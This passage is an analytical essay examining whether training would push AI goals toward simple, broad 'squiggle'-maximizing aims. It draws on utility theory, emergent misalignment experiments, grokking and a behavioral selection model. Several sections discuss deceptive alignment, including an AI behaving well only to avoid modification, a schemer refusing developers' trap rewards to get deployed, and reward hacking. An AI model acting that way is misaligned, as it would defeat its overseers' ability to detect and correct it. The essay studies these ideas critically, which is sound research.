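Abel and colleagues also generated random sets of acceptable behaviours in small artificial worlds, mostly with four states and three actions, and used an algorithm to check whether any reward fitted each set. They tested 200 sets for each setting. Nearly every setting had some sets that no reward could express, and the share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable behaviours became less alike. The team warned that such trends may not hold in general.

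If a designer wants only one behaviour, which depends only on the current state, a per-step reward is always enough. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making (2022)* constructs such a reward by giving +1 for the desired action in each state and −1 for any other. A per-step reward may not be enough when a goal treats several different behaviours as equally good, or also ranks the imperfect ones.

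Skalse and Abate found similar limits on what a Markov reward can express. Suppose a delivery robot has one reward for safety and another for speed. A single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on both only if the ranking gives each a fixed weight. This rules out "put safety first and use speed only to break ties" and, except in special cases, "go as fast as possible once safety reaches a certain level". It is also hard to express "you should always be able to return to the start", which depends on what the robot could do as well as what it does. For any known environment, one can write a reward that has the right effect, but no single reward works in every environment. These instructions are all short, so they are further examples of simple goals that aren't decomposable.

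Rationality in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense doesn't remove these limits. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* shows that a rational agent may need a multiplier as well as a reward, so that u(now, later) = r(now) + m(now) × u(later). For instance, an injury might halve a runner's enjoyment of everything that follows. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling (2022) set out to specify exactly which requirements on goals make the hypothesis true. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) lists these as von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference, which roughly requires an experience to contribute the same amount whatever comes after it. So an AI can be perfectly rational about risk and still have a goal that doesn't add up over time.

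The employer in the example could avoid the problem by paying the guard at the end of his round, based on the state of both doors. That works because it treats the whole round as one part. Any goal becomes additive if the parts are large enough, since a single part can be the entire history of the universe. We therefore learn little from knowing that a goal is additive unless we also know how large the parts are.

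### From small parts to tiny squiggles

Ngo argues that, other things equal, a goal is more decomposable if its parts are smaller, so the most decomposable goals would concern very small pieces of space. This is why he writes about molecular squiggles. By contrast, nobody could measure how much freedom or justice there is in a cubic nanometre, even in principle.

The ten-cell world gives some support for this. If we divide the cells into equal blocks and score every block by the same rule, with an empty block scoring zero, the rule needs one number for each non-empty arrangement of a block. That is one number for single cells, three for blocks of two, 31 for blocks of five, and 1,023 for a single block of ten. Smaller blocks therefore make the longest possible rule shorter. But a rule for a large block can also be short, as parity is, so this doesn't show that the shortest rules are about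 small blocks.

If the argument worked, it would also favor goals about things smaller than squiggles. The shape of a forty-atom squiggle is a relation between its atoms, so, like freedom, it can't be found in a volume that holds only one atom. The most decomposable goals would be about single particles, as in Carlsmith's example of maximizing hydrogen. This would make little difference to humans, but it means that Ngo has to explain why simplification stops at molecules rather than earlier, at villages or people.

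The reader who raised the example of the dog objected that image-recognition systems develop in the opposite direction. A convolutional neural network applies the same small filters at every position in a picture, much like a local rule applied to every cell. Each later layer combines neighbouring results from the layer before. If each filter covers three pixels by three, a unit in the first layer depends on an area three pixels wide, and a unit in the tenth layer on one 21 pixels wide. The deeper layers represent things most compactly, for example with a yes or no for "dog", and their features also cover the most space. The reader therefore expected an advanced AI to care about larger structures, and about longer stretches of time too if it evaluates music or films.

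Ngo answered that, under his broad definition of a representation, the representation of a dog is less simple than one active neuron suggests. But by the same definition, the representation of a molecular squiggle includes those of atoms, bonds and whatever else the system needs to recognize or build one.

Ngo himself had raised a version of the scale objection in 2023, in *Value systematization*. He argued that if simplicity depends on the concepts an agent already has, the simplest values need not be very low-level, because even a superintelligence wouldn't describe everything at the lowest level. Like a human, it would have a hierarchical world model, with concepts at many scales. "Maximizing power" or "maximizing intelligence" could therefore be quite simple for it, and "maximizing human flourishing" might not be much more complex. None of these goals adds up over cubic nanometres. An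 army's power, for example, depends on the other armies nearby. The 2024 essay makes the case for squiggles without answering this objection. The objection remains strong, because a system can hardly predict people and governments well without large-scale concepts.

Another reader questioned whether an AI's goals would be about pieces of physical space. An AI turns digital inputs into digital outputs, and the reader thought any tendency towards simplicity would act on that process, so goals about particular configurations of the universe might not be simple. The smallest parts a language model deals with are tokens, and the ten-cell count gives no reason to prefer cubic nanometres to tokens.

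### The cheapest thing that counts

Yudkowsky guesses that squiggles would be small because smaller objects take less material, a reason that doesn't depend on compression. If an AI gets one point per object and has a fixed amount of material, it scores highest by making the lightest object that still counts. A tonne of nickel makes 1,000 twists of one kilogram each, or about 2.6 × 10²⁶ twists of forty atoms each. Yudkowsky compares this to people buying cookies that cost a dollar instead of a hundred thousand dollars, which leaves them more money for other pleasures.

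The object an AI wants doesn't have to be simple. An AI that wanted mechanical clocks with a thousand gears would make each clock as small as it could while keeping all the gears. Yudkowsky's argument therefore implies that an AI would make tiny things even if its goals remained complicated, whereas Ngo's implies this only if tiny things are the simplest things to want.

Whether the AI builds small objects depends on how they are scored. If the score rises in proportion to an object's weight, small objects have no advantage. If it rises faster than the weight, the AI should build one enormous object. If only giant clocks count, the AI will build the smallest clocks that qualify as giant. The smallest object may also not be the most efficient to make, since assembling things atom by atom could take more energy than the saved nickel is worth.

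One of Ngo's readers compared this to CoastRunners, a video game about boat racing. An AI that was supposed to win races instead learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly for points. Points in the game add up over time, and hitting those targets was an easier way to earn them than finishing the course. The reader suggested that if any one part of a superintelligence's motivation were decomposable, the superintelligence would look for the best way to maximize that part, which would presumably be to make a huge number of copies of something microscopic.

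Whether that part would dominate the others depends on how they combine. Suppose an AI values both clocks and squiggles, and a kilogram of nickel yields 1,000 points as clocks or 2,000 as squiggles. If the AI adds the points, it should turn all its nickel into squiggles, however many clocks it has already given up. If it adds the square root of its clock points to the square root of its squiggle points, it should use a third of the nickel for clocks. So when points add up without diminishing returns, whatever yields the most points per kilogram can take all the nickel, but only up to the limits of what the goal counts. An AI that scored only the squiggles in one room would have no use for more nickel than the room could hold.

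## Why goals without narrow limits may be simple

An AI that wants to fill one room with squiggles would leave nearly all of the universe alone. To get from simple goals to squiggle maximizers, Ngo therefore has to argue that simple goals are also broad in scope. He argues that this goal would be simpler if its limits came from science, as in "on this planet" or "in our lightcone", instead of from human custom.

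### The cost of describing a limit

A limit is one more thing to describe, and "room" is hard to describe exactly. The AI would have to decide whether the room includes the doorway, the inside of a fitted cupboard, or the gap above a false ceiling. If a builder knocks down a wall, the room may have grown or it may no longer exist. People settle such cases by thinking about what the space is for, which requires knowing a lot about how people live. "On this planet" is easier to define, though the AI would still need a rule for satellites and the upper atmosphere.

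The lightcone raises almost none. If the AI is at place x₀ at time t₀, a squiggle at place x and time t counts when |x − x₀| ≤ c(t − t₀), where c is the speed of light. (The expansion of the universe complicates the formula, but it doesn't bring in any human norms.)

However, a narrow limit can be just as exact as the lightcone. "Within three metres of this point for the next hour" avoids unclear cases such as doorways, and it needs only two more numbers than the lightcone does, which take a few bits each if they are round. So the room example shows that human concepts can be complicated to define from scratch, but it doesn't show that small regions are. An AI that already uses the concept of a room to predict people may not even need to define it again, since its goal could refer to the existing concept. Broad scope probably does make a goal shorter, but even a weak pressure towards narrow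 scope could outweigh the difference.

### What a broad goal can use

A goal's scope determines how much an AI gains from more resources. A room five metres long, four wide and two and a half high can hold at most about 445 tonnes of solid nickel, so an AI with the room goal has no use for more than that as material. An AI with the planetary goal could use all the nickel on Earth, and one with the lightcone goal could use every galaxy it can reach.

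The room goal might still give an AI some reason to acquire resources. "In this room" sets no time limit, so the AI might want guards, a backup power supply and the land next door to stop anyone from clearing out the squiggles. But if the squiggles already had a 99% chance of surviving, perfect security would raise the expected number by only about 1%, whereas an AI with the lightcone goal could double its score by converting twice as many galaxies. Adding "for the next hour" to the room goal would leave the AI even less to gain from more resources.

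### Why Ngo gave up unbounded goals

An earlier version of Ngo's essay used a goal with no limit, "increase the number of squiggles as much as possible", which might seem the shortest option. Ngo changed it after Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, pointed out that unbounded utility functions, whose scores have no upper limit, violate constraints on rational choice.

The St Petersburg gamble shows the problem. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss *n*, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ, the AI receives 2ⁿ squiggles. If its utility is the number of squiggles, the expected value of the gamble is

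½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. The AI should therefore give up a certain million squiggles in order to play. Yet fifteen times out of sixteen the gamble pays 16 squiggles or fewer, and it pays more than a million only once in 524,288 plays.

The gamble has infinite expected value but every prize is finite, so the AI would prefer the gamble to any prize it could win. Whatever it won, it would trade the prize for even a 50% chance of playing again, because half of an infinite expected value is still infinite. According to the sure-thing principle, an agent that would make the same choice whatever it learned should make that choice before learning anything. So the AI should swap the original gamble for a 50% chance of a second one, which means treating a 50% chance of something good as no worse than having it for certain.

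The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a more general result in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*. His proof doesn't calculate expected values or assume that the agent has a utility function. It needs only preferences between gambles, and it shows that these preferences can't satisfy all of the following conditions:

- Antisymmetry: the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
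- Dominance: if the agent replaces every prize in a gamble with something it prefers, it prefers the new gamble.
- Unbounded utilities: there is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before. This means that the agent would give up any outcome in the series for a coin toss between the next one and some fixed poor outcome.

To see why, suppose an AI has a gamble that gives nothing with probability 1/2, 1 squiggle with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, 9 with probability 1/16, and so on. A second gamble replaces each outcome with a coin toss between nothing and the next prize up. Nothing becomes a toss for 1 squiggle, 1 becomes a toss for 3, which is worth 1.5, and 3 becomes a toss for 9, which is worth 4.5. The AI prefers every replacement, so by dominance it prefers the second gamble.

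But the chance of 1 squiggle in the new gamble is ½ × ½ = ¼, the chance of 3 is ¼ × ½ = ⅛, the chance of 9 is 1/16, and so on, and the remaining half pays nothing. This is the gamble the AI started with, so the AI prefers a gamble to that same gamble, which violates antisymmetry.

The problem gets worse if outcomes can also be arbitrarily bad. Suppose a gamble has outcomes worth 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Weighting each outcome by its probability and adding them in pairs from the beginning gives ½ − ¾ = −¼, then 9/8 − 27/16 = −9/16, and every later pair is also a loss. Counting the first outcome separately gives a gain of ½, and pairing the rest gives −¾ + 9/8 = +⅜ and further gains after that. The same gamble therefore looks both worse and better than nothing. A pure squiggle maximizer wouldn't have this version of the problem, since there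 can't be fewer than zero squiggles.

Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to give up unbounded utilities. An agent that keeps them could refuse to compare infinitely good gambles, but then it might not care about doubling the chance of every good result. It could instead ignore very small probabilities, but then combining several gambles might reverse its preferences. He also considers giving up probabilities as a way to describe uncertainty. Another participant in the debate replied that every theory gives strange results for such gambles, so principles designed for finite cases may simply need adjusting.

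A commenter on Christiano's post thought unbounded utilities were acceptable if extremely good outcomes were sufficiently unlikely. For example, the expected value would be finite if the chance of 2ⁿ squiggles shrank in proportion to 4⁻ⁿ. But another commenter argued that this can't work for an agent that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs and has an unbounded utility function that a computer can evaluate. Huge numbers can have very short descriptions. The expression "10^(10^100)" takes 11 characters, or 88 bits at eight bits each. If the AI halves a hypothesis's probability for every bit, it gives that many squiggles a chance of about one in 3 × 10²⁶, which is far too high to offset their number. So an AI that favours simple explanations of the world would have particular trouble with an unlimited desire for squiggles.

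### Broad but bounded

Ngo takes the violation of rationality constraints as a sign that unbounded goals have hidden complexity. "As many as possible" is short, but an AI that reflected on it would need extra rules for handling infinite gambles. The fix might be short, though. If *n* is the number of squiggles, the function U = *n*/(*n* + K) never reaches 1, and it adds only one constant, K, and a little arithmetic. But like a square root, it means the goal's total value is no longer the sum of the values of its small parts.

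The lightcone goal can keep both properties. If only a finite amount of matter is within reach, only a finite number of squiggles can exist there, so the AI can count one point for each and the total stays bounded. One of Christiano's commenters suggested multiplying the greatest possible density of information by the volume of the future lightcone. If the result is finite, there are finitely many possible outcomes and the theorem doesn't apply. But this only works if the AI is certain about the physics. If it gives some probability to arbitrarily large lightcones or arbitrarily dense squiggles, the infinite gambles are possible again.

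Broad scope and unbounded utility are therefore different things. An AI that maximizes *n*/(*n* + K) over everything that exists has a broad goal and a bounded utility function. A gambler who cares only about tonight's winnings at one table has a narrow goal, but his utility is unbounded if he values every additional dollar equally and the table has no limit on stakes.

"Our lightcone" may also be less precise than it looks. Ngo credits Alex Zhu with pointing out that the phrase is problematic if there are many universes, but doesn't pursue the problem. If copies of the AI exist in several universes, "our" doesn't identify a single region. The AI would have to specify which copy it means, or count squiggles in every universe, which could make the total infinite again. One reader suggested that an AI might instead come to care about abstract algorithms and mathematical structures wherever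 they occur. It would then want computing hardware to influence those structures, and would have no use for squiggles.

### Goals about answers

Treating a limit as something added to a goal assumes that the goal starts out covering the whole world. It does if the utility function is a program U(h), where h is a complete history of the world. But one of Ngo's readers viewed an AI as turning digital inputs into digital outputs. On that view, its goal might instead be U(x, y), where x is an input and y is an output.

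A program that translates English into French might have the goal that its output y say in French what its input x says in English. This goal covers only one translation, but it doesn't have to describe a limit, because it refers to nothing outside x and y. "Produce as many accurate translations as possible in our lightcone" is longer, because it needs some way of representing other translations, the future, and the effects of y on both. For this program, a goal about the universe is therefore longer than a goal about one answer, which is the reverse of Ngo's ranking.

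Another reader asked why such a system would have terminal goals at all. If training only rewards an AI for answering one kind of question, the AI needs a process that produces the answers. An agent could use that process to pursue some larger goal, but the process alone is simpler than the process plus an agent.

The objection is strongest for systems that answer one question at a time. But if a company trains an AI to run a warehouse for a month, the reward depends on what happens to the warehouse after thousands of actions. The AI then needs a model of the world beyond its next output, and it has to represent "this warehouse, this month" as a limit. Language models already have concepts of both the universe and the current answer, so a goal could refer to either one, and there is no obvious reason why referring to the current answer would make the goal more complex. Whether broad scope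 is simpler therefore depends on the tasks an AI learns and the concepts it uses for them.

### Does a network find limits costly?

Experiments on language models have tested whether a network learns an unlimited behaviour more easily than a limited one. The limits in these experiments are on subject matter, so the results do not show whether a model's goals extend over space and time. The two kinds of limit are independent. For example, a model could give harmful answers on every subject but have no goal beyond the answer it is writing.

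The experiments build on the discovery of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one narrow area can make it misaligned in many others. For instance, a model that learns to give bad medical advice may start praising Hitler or talking about world domination. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the discovery became public had not expected it.

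In the forum post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, which became a conference paper in 2026, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues asked why models trained on a narrow harmful task don't learn only that task. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, and it became generally misaligned. When they mixed in good advice on other subjects, the general misalignment still appeared even when only a sixth of the examples were bad. With enough good advice to remove it, the model hardly learned to give bad medical advice either.

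The team succeeded by adding a penalty to the training. They had GPT-4o rewrite the medical examples as parallel ones about subjects such as finance, then penalized the chat model for answering these differently from its original version. They measured the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as de Blanc did for his corridors.

| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
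|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice on other subjects | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice, with a penalty for changes elsewhere | up to 65% | 0% |

With a weak penalty, some models seemed misaligned only about medicine, but became generally misaligned when the team scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made. These models had learned the general behaviour and were suppressing it, so the team used stronger penalties for the comparison.

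Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and general solutions for three kinds of fine-tuning, all applied to layer 24. The first trained a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. The other two trained low-rank adapters, small added matrices that change the model's behaviour while its original parameters stay fixed. One adapter had rank 1, the simplest possible, and the other had rank 32.

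The researchers called a solution efficient if it fitted the bad medical advice well with only a small change to the model. To measure this, they multiplied each learned change by a range of factors and recorded the training loss, which is lower when the model predicts the training text better. The narrow solutions usually needed a larger change to reach their best loss, and even then their loss was higher than that of the general solutions.

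To measure stability, the team added noise by replacing each learned change x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is a random change at right angles to x. With ε = 0.6, for example, the result is 0.8x + 0.6y. If x and y are equally large, the overall size of the change stays the same. The narrow solutions got worse faster than the general ones in all three set-ups. When the team removed the penalty and kept training, both the steering vector and the adapters drifted back to general misalignment.

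One member of the team suggested an explanation much like Ngo's point about limits. A narrow model needs something like an "if medical" test before it gives bad advice, and the test can fail. Training penalizes such failures heavily. Suppose a general model always gives the next token in the training example a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit. A narrow model gives it 0.6 in 95% of cases, but in the other 5% its test fails and it gives only 0.001. Its average loss is 0.95 × 0.737 + 0.05 × 9.966, or about 1.2 bits, so its rare failures make it worse overall even though it is usually better.

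The team member offered this only as a possibility, and a commenter doubted it. The commenter argued that models are very good at recognizing medical questions, and that a model unsure whether a question is medical could lean towards "yes" without wanting to invite Hitler to dinner. Another commenter had found it easier to change a model's whole personality than to teach it an arbitrary condition, such as giving good answers only when the user supplies a password.

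Either way, the limit seems to require something extra from the network, which gives Ngo's argument some support. But the training without a penalty used only medical questions, so it did not discourage a general model from behaving badly elsewhere. The general behaviour also relied on a broad concept of misalignment that the model had apparently learned from human writing. Even on medical questions, the general solution changed the model's answers about twice as much as the narrow one, despite needing a smaller change to its parameters. For this reason, an AI might extend a familiar human concept very widely without ever coming to prefer squiggles.

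Later studies differ on how robust the effect is. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to see whether fine-tuning could settle on a different solution. They found no strong runs that both fitted the narrow data equally well and left the model better aligned in general, which fits the earlier results. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found emergent misalignment more brittle than earlier work had suggested. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Once the lengths matched, the quick recovery disappeared, and the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

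## How training could simplify an AI's goals without changing its behaviour

Ngo argues that an AI's goal can change while the AI continues to behave well. This answers the objection that reward should keep an AI from adopting a useless goal, even if simple goals have some advantage. An AI that made squiggles during training would do badly at the tasks its developers set, and gradient descent would adjust its parameters until it stopped making them.

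Suppose developers train an AI to keep company accounts, and it acquires a broad goal, such as covering the planet in forest. It also comes to understand how its training works. If it neglects the accounts, the developers will alter it, and the altered AI may not care about forests. So it keeps the accounts as well as it can and waits until it has more freedom, which is called deceptive alignment. An AI that wanted to cover the planet in desert would reason in the same way and enter the same figures. Both AIs earn the same reward, so reward doesn't favour either goal. If training also has a slight bias towards simpler goals, that bias becomes the main remaining influence on the AI's goal, which can then grow simpler for as long as training lasts.

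Even an AI that really wants people to flourish might decide that it can best help them by scoring well now and keeping its influence for later. From then on, it would behave just as well if its goal changed, so reward would no longer keep the goal from changing. *Value systematization* describes this as a fairly continuous process, in which good behaviour turns from something the AI wants for its own sake into a means to something else. The goal might even change only after training, much as a politician might think seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election.

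The mechanism applies only to an AI that already has a long-term goal and behaves well for strategic reasons, because the reward any other AI receives still depends on what it wants.

### A toy loss

In a toy version, a single number *g* represents the AI's goal and *B* measures how badly the AI does its work. Training minimizes

L = B + λg²,

where λ sets the strength of a penalty on large parameters. Engineers call this kind of penalty weight decay and often use it in real training. Since *B* doesn't depend on *g*, the slope of the loss with respect to *g* is 2λg. A training step of size η therefore changes *g* to (1 − 2ηλ)g. If 2ηλ is 0.01, *g* shrinks by 1% per step. Starting from 1, it falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, after 100 steps, and to about 0.00004 after 1,000. The AI's work stays exactly as good throughout, so developers who checked only the accounts would notice nothing.

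In practice, the AI's goal might slightly affect its work. Suppose the AI works slightly better when *g* is 1, which adds a term c(g − 1)² to *B*. The loss is then lowest at g = c/(c + λ). If *c* is ten times λ, *g* settles at 0.91, and if *c* is a tenth of λ, it settles at 0.09. So the goal changes a lot only if its effect on reward is weak compared with the pressure towards simplicity. But that pressure may be tiny, since on one of Carlsmith's estimates a simpler goal would save only a few dozen parameters.

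Some goals probably do slightly reduce the reward an AI gets. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a forum post from December 2025, points out that a scheming AI may struggle to tell a real opportunity to attack from a trap set by its developers. If it falls for the trap, training can remove the goal that led it to attack. Training also changes parameters somewhat at random. If these random changes are stronger than the pressure towards simplicity, the goal will change randomly instead of becoming simpler, and it may well end up complicated, because complicated goals far outnumber simple ones.

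### A smaller number is not a simpler goal

Even if *g* shrinks as the toy loss predicts, the goal doesn't become simpler. Writing 0.37 takes no fewer digits than writing 1. Suppose the goal has two parts, with a weight of 3 on forests and 4 on lakes. After 100 steps the weights are about 1.1 and 1.5, still in the ratio of 3 to 4. The AI makes the same trade-offs between forests and lakes as before, because multiplying a utility function by a positive constant doesn't change how an agent ranks gambles.

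The goal becomes simple when *g* reaches zero, but the AI then has no goal left. It kept the accounts only to get its forests, so it now has no reason to keep them, and *B* rises. The assumption that *B* doesn't depend on *g* must therefore fail before *g* reaches zero, unless the AI has some other motive for good work, in which case it no longer needs the hidden goal.

Ngo's argument requires a penalty on the length of a goal's description, but weight decay penalizes large weights. In *Value systematization*, he mentions weight decay as one source of simplicity, but says that we would ideally measure simplicity in terms of circuits (groups of connected weights that do a particular job) rather than individual weights.

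### Learning to add from one example

The mathematics of weight decay is still useful here because it describes how a network can change after its training performance stops improving. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) studies a loss of the same form: the error on the training data plus λ times the sum of the squared parameters. The paper's smallest model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that add to 2 fit this example perfectly.

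Starting from weights of −1 and 1, the model soon reaches about 0 and 2, which gets its one example right but would give 10 for 3 + 5. The error has almost vanished, so further learning is "driven entirely by weight decay". The weights slowly move to about 1 and 1, which give the right sum for any two numbers. Musat proved a more general version for networks with more parameters than they need to memorize their data. If the learning steps and the weight decay are small enough, such a network keeps fitting the data and moves in the direction that shrinks its parameters fastest.

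Here the training answer stays the same while the answers to new questions change, as Ngo's argument requires. But weight decay has replaced a solution that uses one weight with one that uses two, because 1² + 1² is less than 0² + 2². Now let w₁ be the accounting AI's motivation to do good work for the sake of forests, and w₂ its motivation to do good work for its own sake. If good work requires a total motivation of 2, an AI that starts as a pure deceiver, with weights of 2 and 0, will also drift to about 1 and 1. It gains a second motive, which is the one its developers wanted.

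Weight decay doesn't always spread things out like this. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a model where the strength of a useful feature depends on the product of two weights, *u* and *v*. The smallest u² + v² that gives a product of θ is 2|θ|, so the weight decay penalty rises in proportion to the size of the product instead of its square. If motives worked like this, an AI wouldn't reduce the penalty by splitting its motivation between two motives with equal penalties. If one had a smaller penalty, weight decay would favour it and remove the other. This is closer to what Ngo wants, because training would favour the motive with the smallest penalty that still leads to good behaviour, though that motive might be wanting to do the accounts.

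Gning and Dohmatob's model also contains something very like the toy loss. One faint feature always reveals the right answer, while the others are pure noise. If there are more noise features than training examples, the model can fit every example using noise alone. The error then stops depending on the useful feature, and weight decay shrinks that feature's strength θ at a rate of 2λθ until it reaches zero. This erases the one useful thing the model had learned rather than simplifying it, so on new data the model is right only 50% of the time, no better than chance.

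### Grokking

Ngo's shortest summary of value systematization is "grokking values". Grokking happens when a network memorizes its training examples and later, suddenly, learns to handle new ones. The best-known example is clock arithmetic, where numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit. On a clock with 97 hours, 90 + 10 = 3.

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained small networks on 1,882 of the 9,409 possible sums on this clock. In one run, a two-layer network got every training sum right by step 1,000, but its accuracy on the other sums stayed at around 20% for thousands of steps and passed 99% only at step 33,000. The timing varied a lot among five runs of the same kind. One took more than 200,000 steps to reach high accuracy on the other sums, and another never did in the 400,000 steps allowed.

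The strength of weight decay mattered most. Manir and Rupa ran a four-layer network three times at each of several strengths:

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average delay between learning the training sums and the new ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | more than 400,000 steps |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 steps |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 steps |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | about 45,000 steps |
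| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | about 25,000 steps |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | the network couldn't even learn the training sums |

The networks also became more orderly inside, and after grokking they represented the numbers mainly as a few regular waves, somewhat like positions around a clock face. Five wave frequencies accounted for about 75% of the pattern in two networks and 98.5% in a third. A compact general method replaced a list of memorized answers long after performance on the training sums had stopped improving.

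However, it is unclear how much of this is due to shrinking weights. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking without weight decay, in networks whose weights kept growing. Gning and Dohmatob also show mathematically that their model can grok without weight decay, and that too much weight decay prevents grokking. So a network can find a simple solution without its weights shrinking. Similarly, *g* can shrink without the goal becoming simpler.

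The training data also constrain grokking far more than they would constrain a hidden goal. A network that learns to add must still get all 1,882 training sums right, and few short rules can do that. In Ngo's mechanism, almost any long-term goal leads to good accounts, so the accounts do little to steer training towards one particular simple goal, let alone the one the developers intended.

### How strongly networks favour simple functions

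The best measurements of simplicity bias come from networks small enough for researchers to estimate how likely each possible function is. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studied functions that turn seven yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so a string of 128 bits can represent each function, and there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The paper measured a function's complexity by how well a standard compression method could shorten its string.

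Researchers gave a ten-layer network random parameters 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. Each extra bit of complexity roughly halved a function's probability.

The team then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance on the test inputs. The networks did much better when the correct function was simple, and the function they found most often was typically even simpler than the correct one. To check that the bias towards simplicity was responsible, the team weakened it by starting from more widely spread random parameters, and the networks made more mistakes on simple functions. Networks that classified handwritten digits and small photographs showed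 the same trend.

This is good evidence that networks favour simple functions, but it doesn't mean that an unconstrained network will find the simplest one. Each extra bit of complexity halves a function's probability but doubles the number of functions, and these effects roughly cancel out. Mingard and colleagues found that a random network was almost equally likely to have any level of complexity. In the network with the weakened bias, complex functions dominated because there were so many more of them, even though each of the simplest functions was still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function.

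If goals followed the same pattern and training left them unconstrained, an AI would be about as likely to end up with a fairly complicated goal as with a very simple one. The bias towards simplicity helps a network find a simple answer when the data have already ruled out most of the complicated ones. By Ngo's own account, training data would rule out very few of a deceptive AI's possible goals. He could reply that Mingard and colleagues studied networks at the point when the networks first fitted their data, and that grokking shows simpler solutions can take over later. Simpler goals could take over in the same way, but that would require a stronger bias than the one Mingard and colleagues measured.

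### Simple goals can produce complicated behaviour

Another problem with applying these results to goals is that Mingard and colleagues measured the complexity of a network's whole table of inputs and outputs, which can be complex even when the goal is simple. In chess, checkmating the opponent is a simple goal, but a table of the best move in every position would be enormous and hard to compress. A player who always moved the leftmost piece that could legally move would have a much simpler table but hardly any goal.

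A squiggle maximizer's table would be complicated too. It would contain correct accounts for every company, as well as whatever the AI would do once nobody could stop it. Shortening the AI's goal could make the table longer. In *Value systematization*, Ngo similarly notes that pursuing simpler values, such as utilitarian ones, might require more complex strategies. He suspects that resolving this problem will take a more sophisticated idea of simplicity.

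A bias towards simple functions might also make deception less likely. An AI that does its job in all circumstances may have a simpler table of inputs and outputs than one that does its job until it gets a chance to seize power. Whether it does depends on how each AI would act outside training, which experiments on seven-input functions can't measure.

### The behavioral selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats simplicity as one influence among several. It describes an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, or computations that affect its actions. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded behaviour. The prediction of which patterns will end up in control depends on how much each one's behaviour leads training to strengthen it, and on other considerations, such as simplicity, that make some patterns more likely from the start.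 This resembles updating a prior with evidence.

The post applies this to a coding AI that earns reward by passing tests and pleasing an automated grader. Three kinds of motivation could lead to the highest possible reward:

- A fitness-seeker wants reward itself, or something closely tied to it, such as having influence after its developers deploy it.
- A schemer wants something it can get only later, such as paperclips in the distant future, and seeks reward as a means to that.
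- A kludge is a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests and flattering the grader, that together produce the rewarded behaviour.

Since all three can earn the same reward, the other considerations have to decide between them, and they point in different directions:

| Consideration | What it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges | one general motive may need fewer parameters than many narrow ones |
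| Counting | schemers over fitness-seekers | a vast number of long-term goals lead to scheming |
| Speed | kludges over fitness-seekers, and fitness-seekers over schemers | narrow habits need the least reasoning, and plans for the distant future need the most |
| Disuse | fitness-seekers over schemers | parts of a network that never affect its behaviour in training may wither |
| Familiarity | the motivations that developers intend | developers can describe them clearly to the AI |

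Simplicity here means the simplicity of everything the network needs to act on a motive. A preference for this kind of simplicity is some reason to expect an AI to have one general motive, but it doesn't single out squiggles from the many long-term goals a schemer could have.

The argument from disuse starts from the same situation as Ngo's mechanism but concludes that training would remove the AI's goal rather than simplify it. If a schemer only ever has to earn reward in training, it never uses the part of itself that would stop pursuing reward once it was free to do something else. Simplifying the goal would save a few parameters, but removing the goal and the reasoning that connects it to good behaviour would save more. The schemer would then gradually turn into an AI that just wants reward. Ngo also suggests in *Value systematization* that training might prune away a misaligned goal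 that rarely affects an AI's actions, which would push against deceptive alignment.

A defender of Ngo's mechanism can answer that a schemer uses its goal all the time, because its goal about forests is the reason it decides to do the accounts properly each time. Training would then preserve the goal, since removing it would make the AI's work worse. But the mechanism then works only in a narrow case, where the AI depends on having some goal, so that training doesn't remove it, yet the content of the goal makes almost no difference to the AI's work. The AI must also not learn the shortcut of wanting reward, or good accounts, directly.

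The developers' own tests could help the schemer survive. For example, if they offered an AI a high reward for doing something harmful, a reward-seeker would accept and reveal itself, while a competent schemer would refuse so that the developers would deploy it. However, training may never get as far as any of the three ideal motivations. According to the post, many current models don't learn to cheat in ways that would have earned them more reward, because they never tried those ways during training. Their behaviour stays closer to what they learned from human text.

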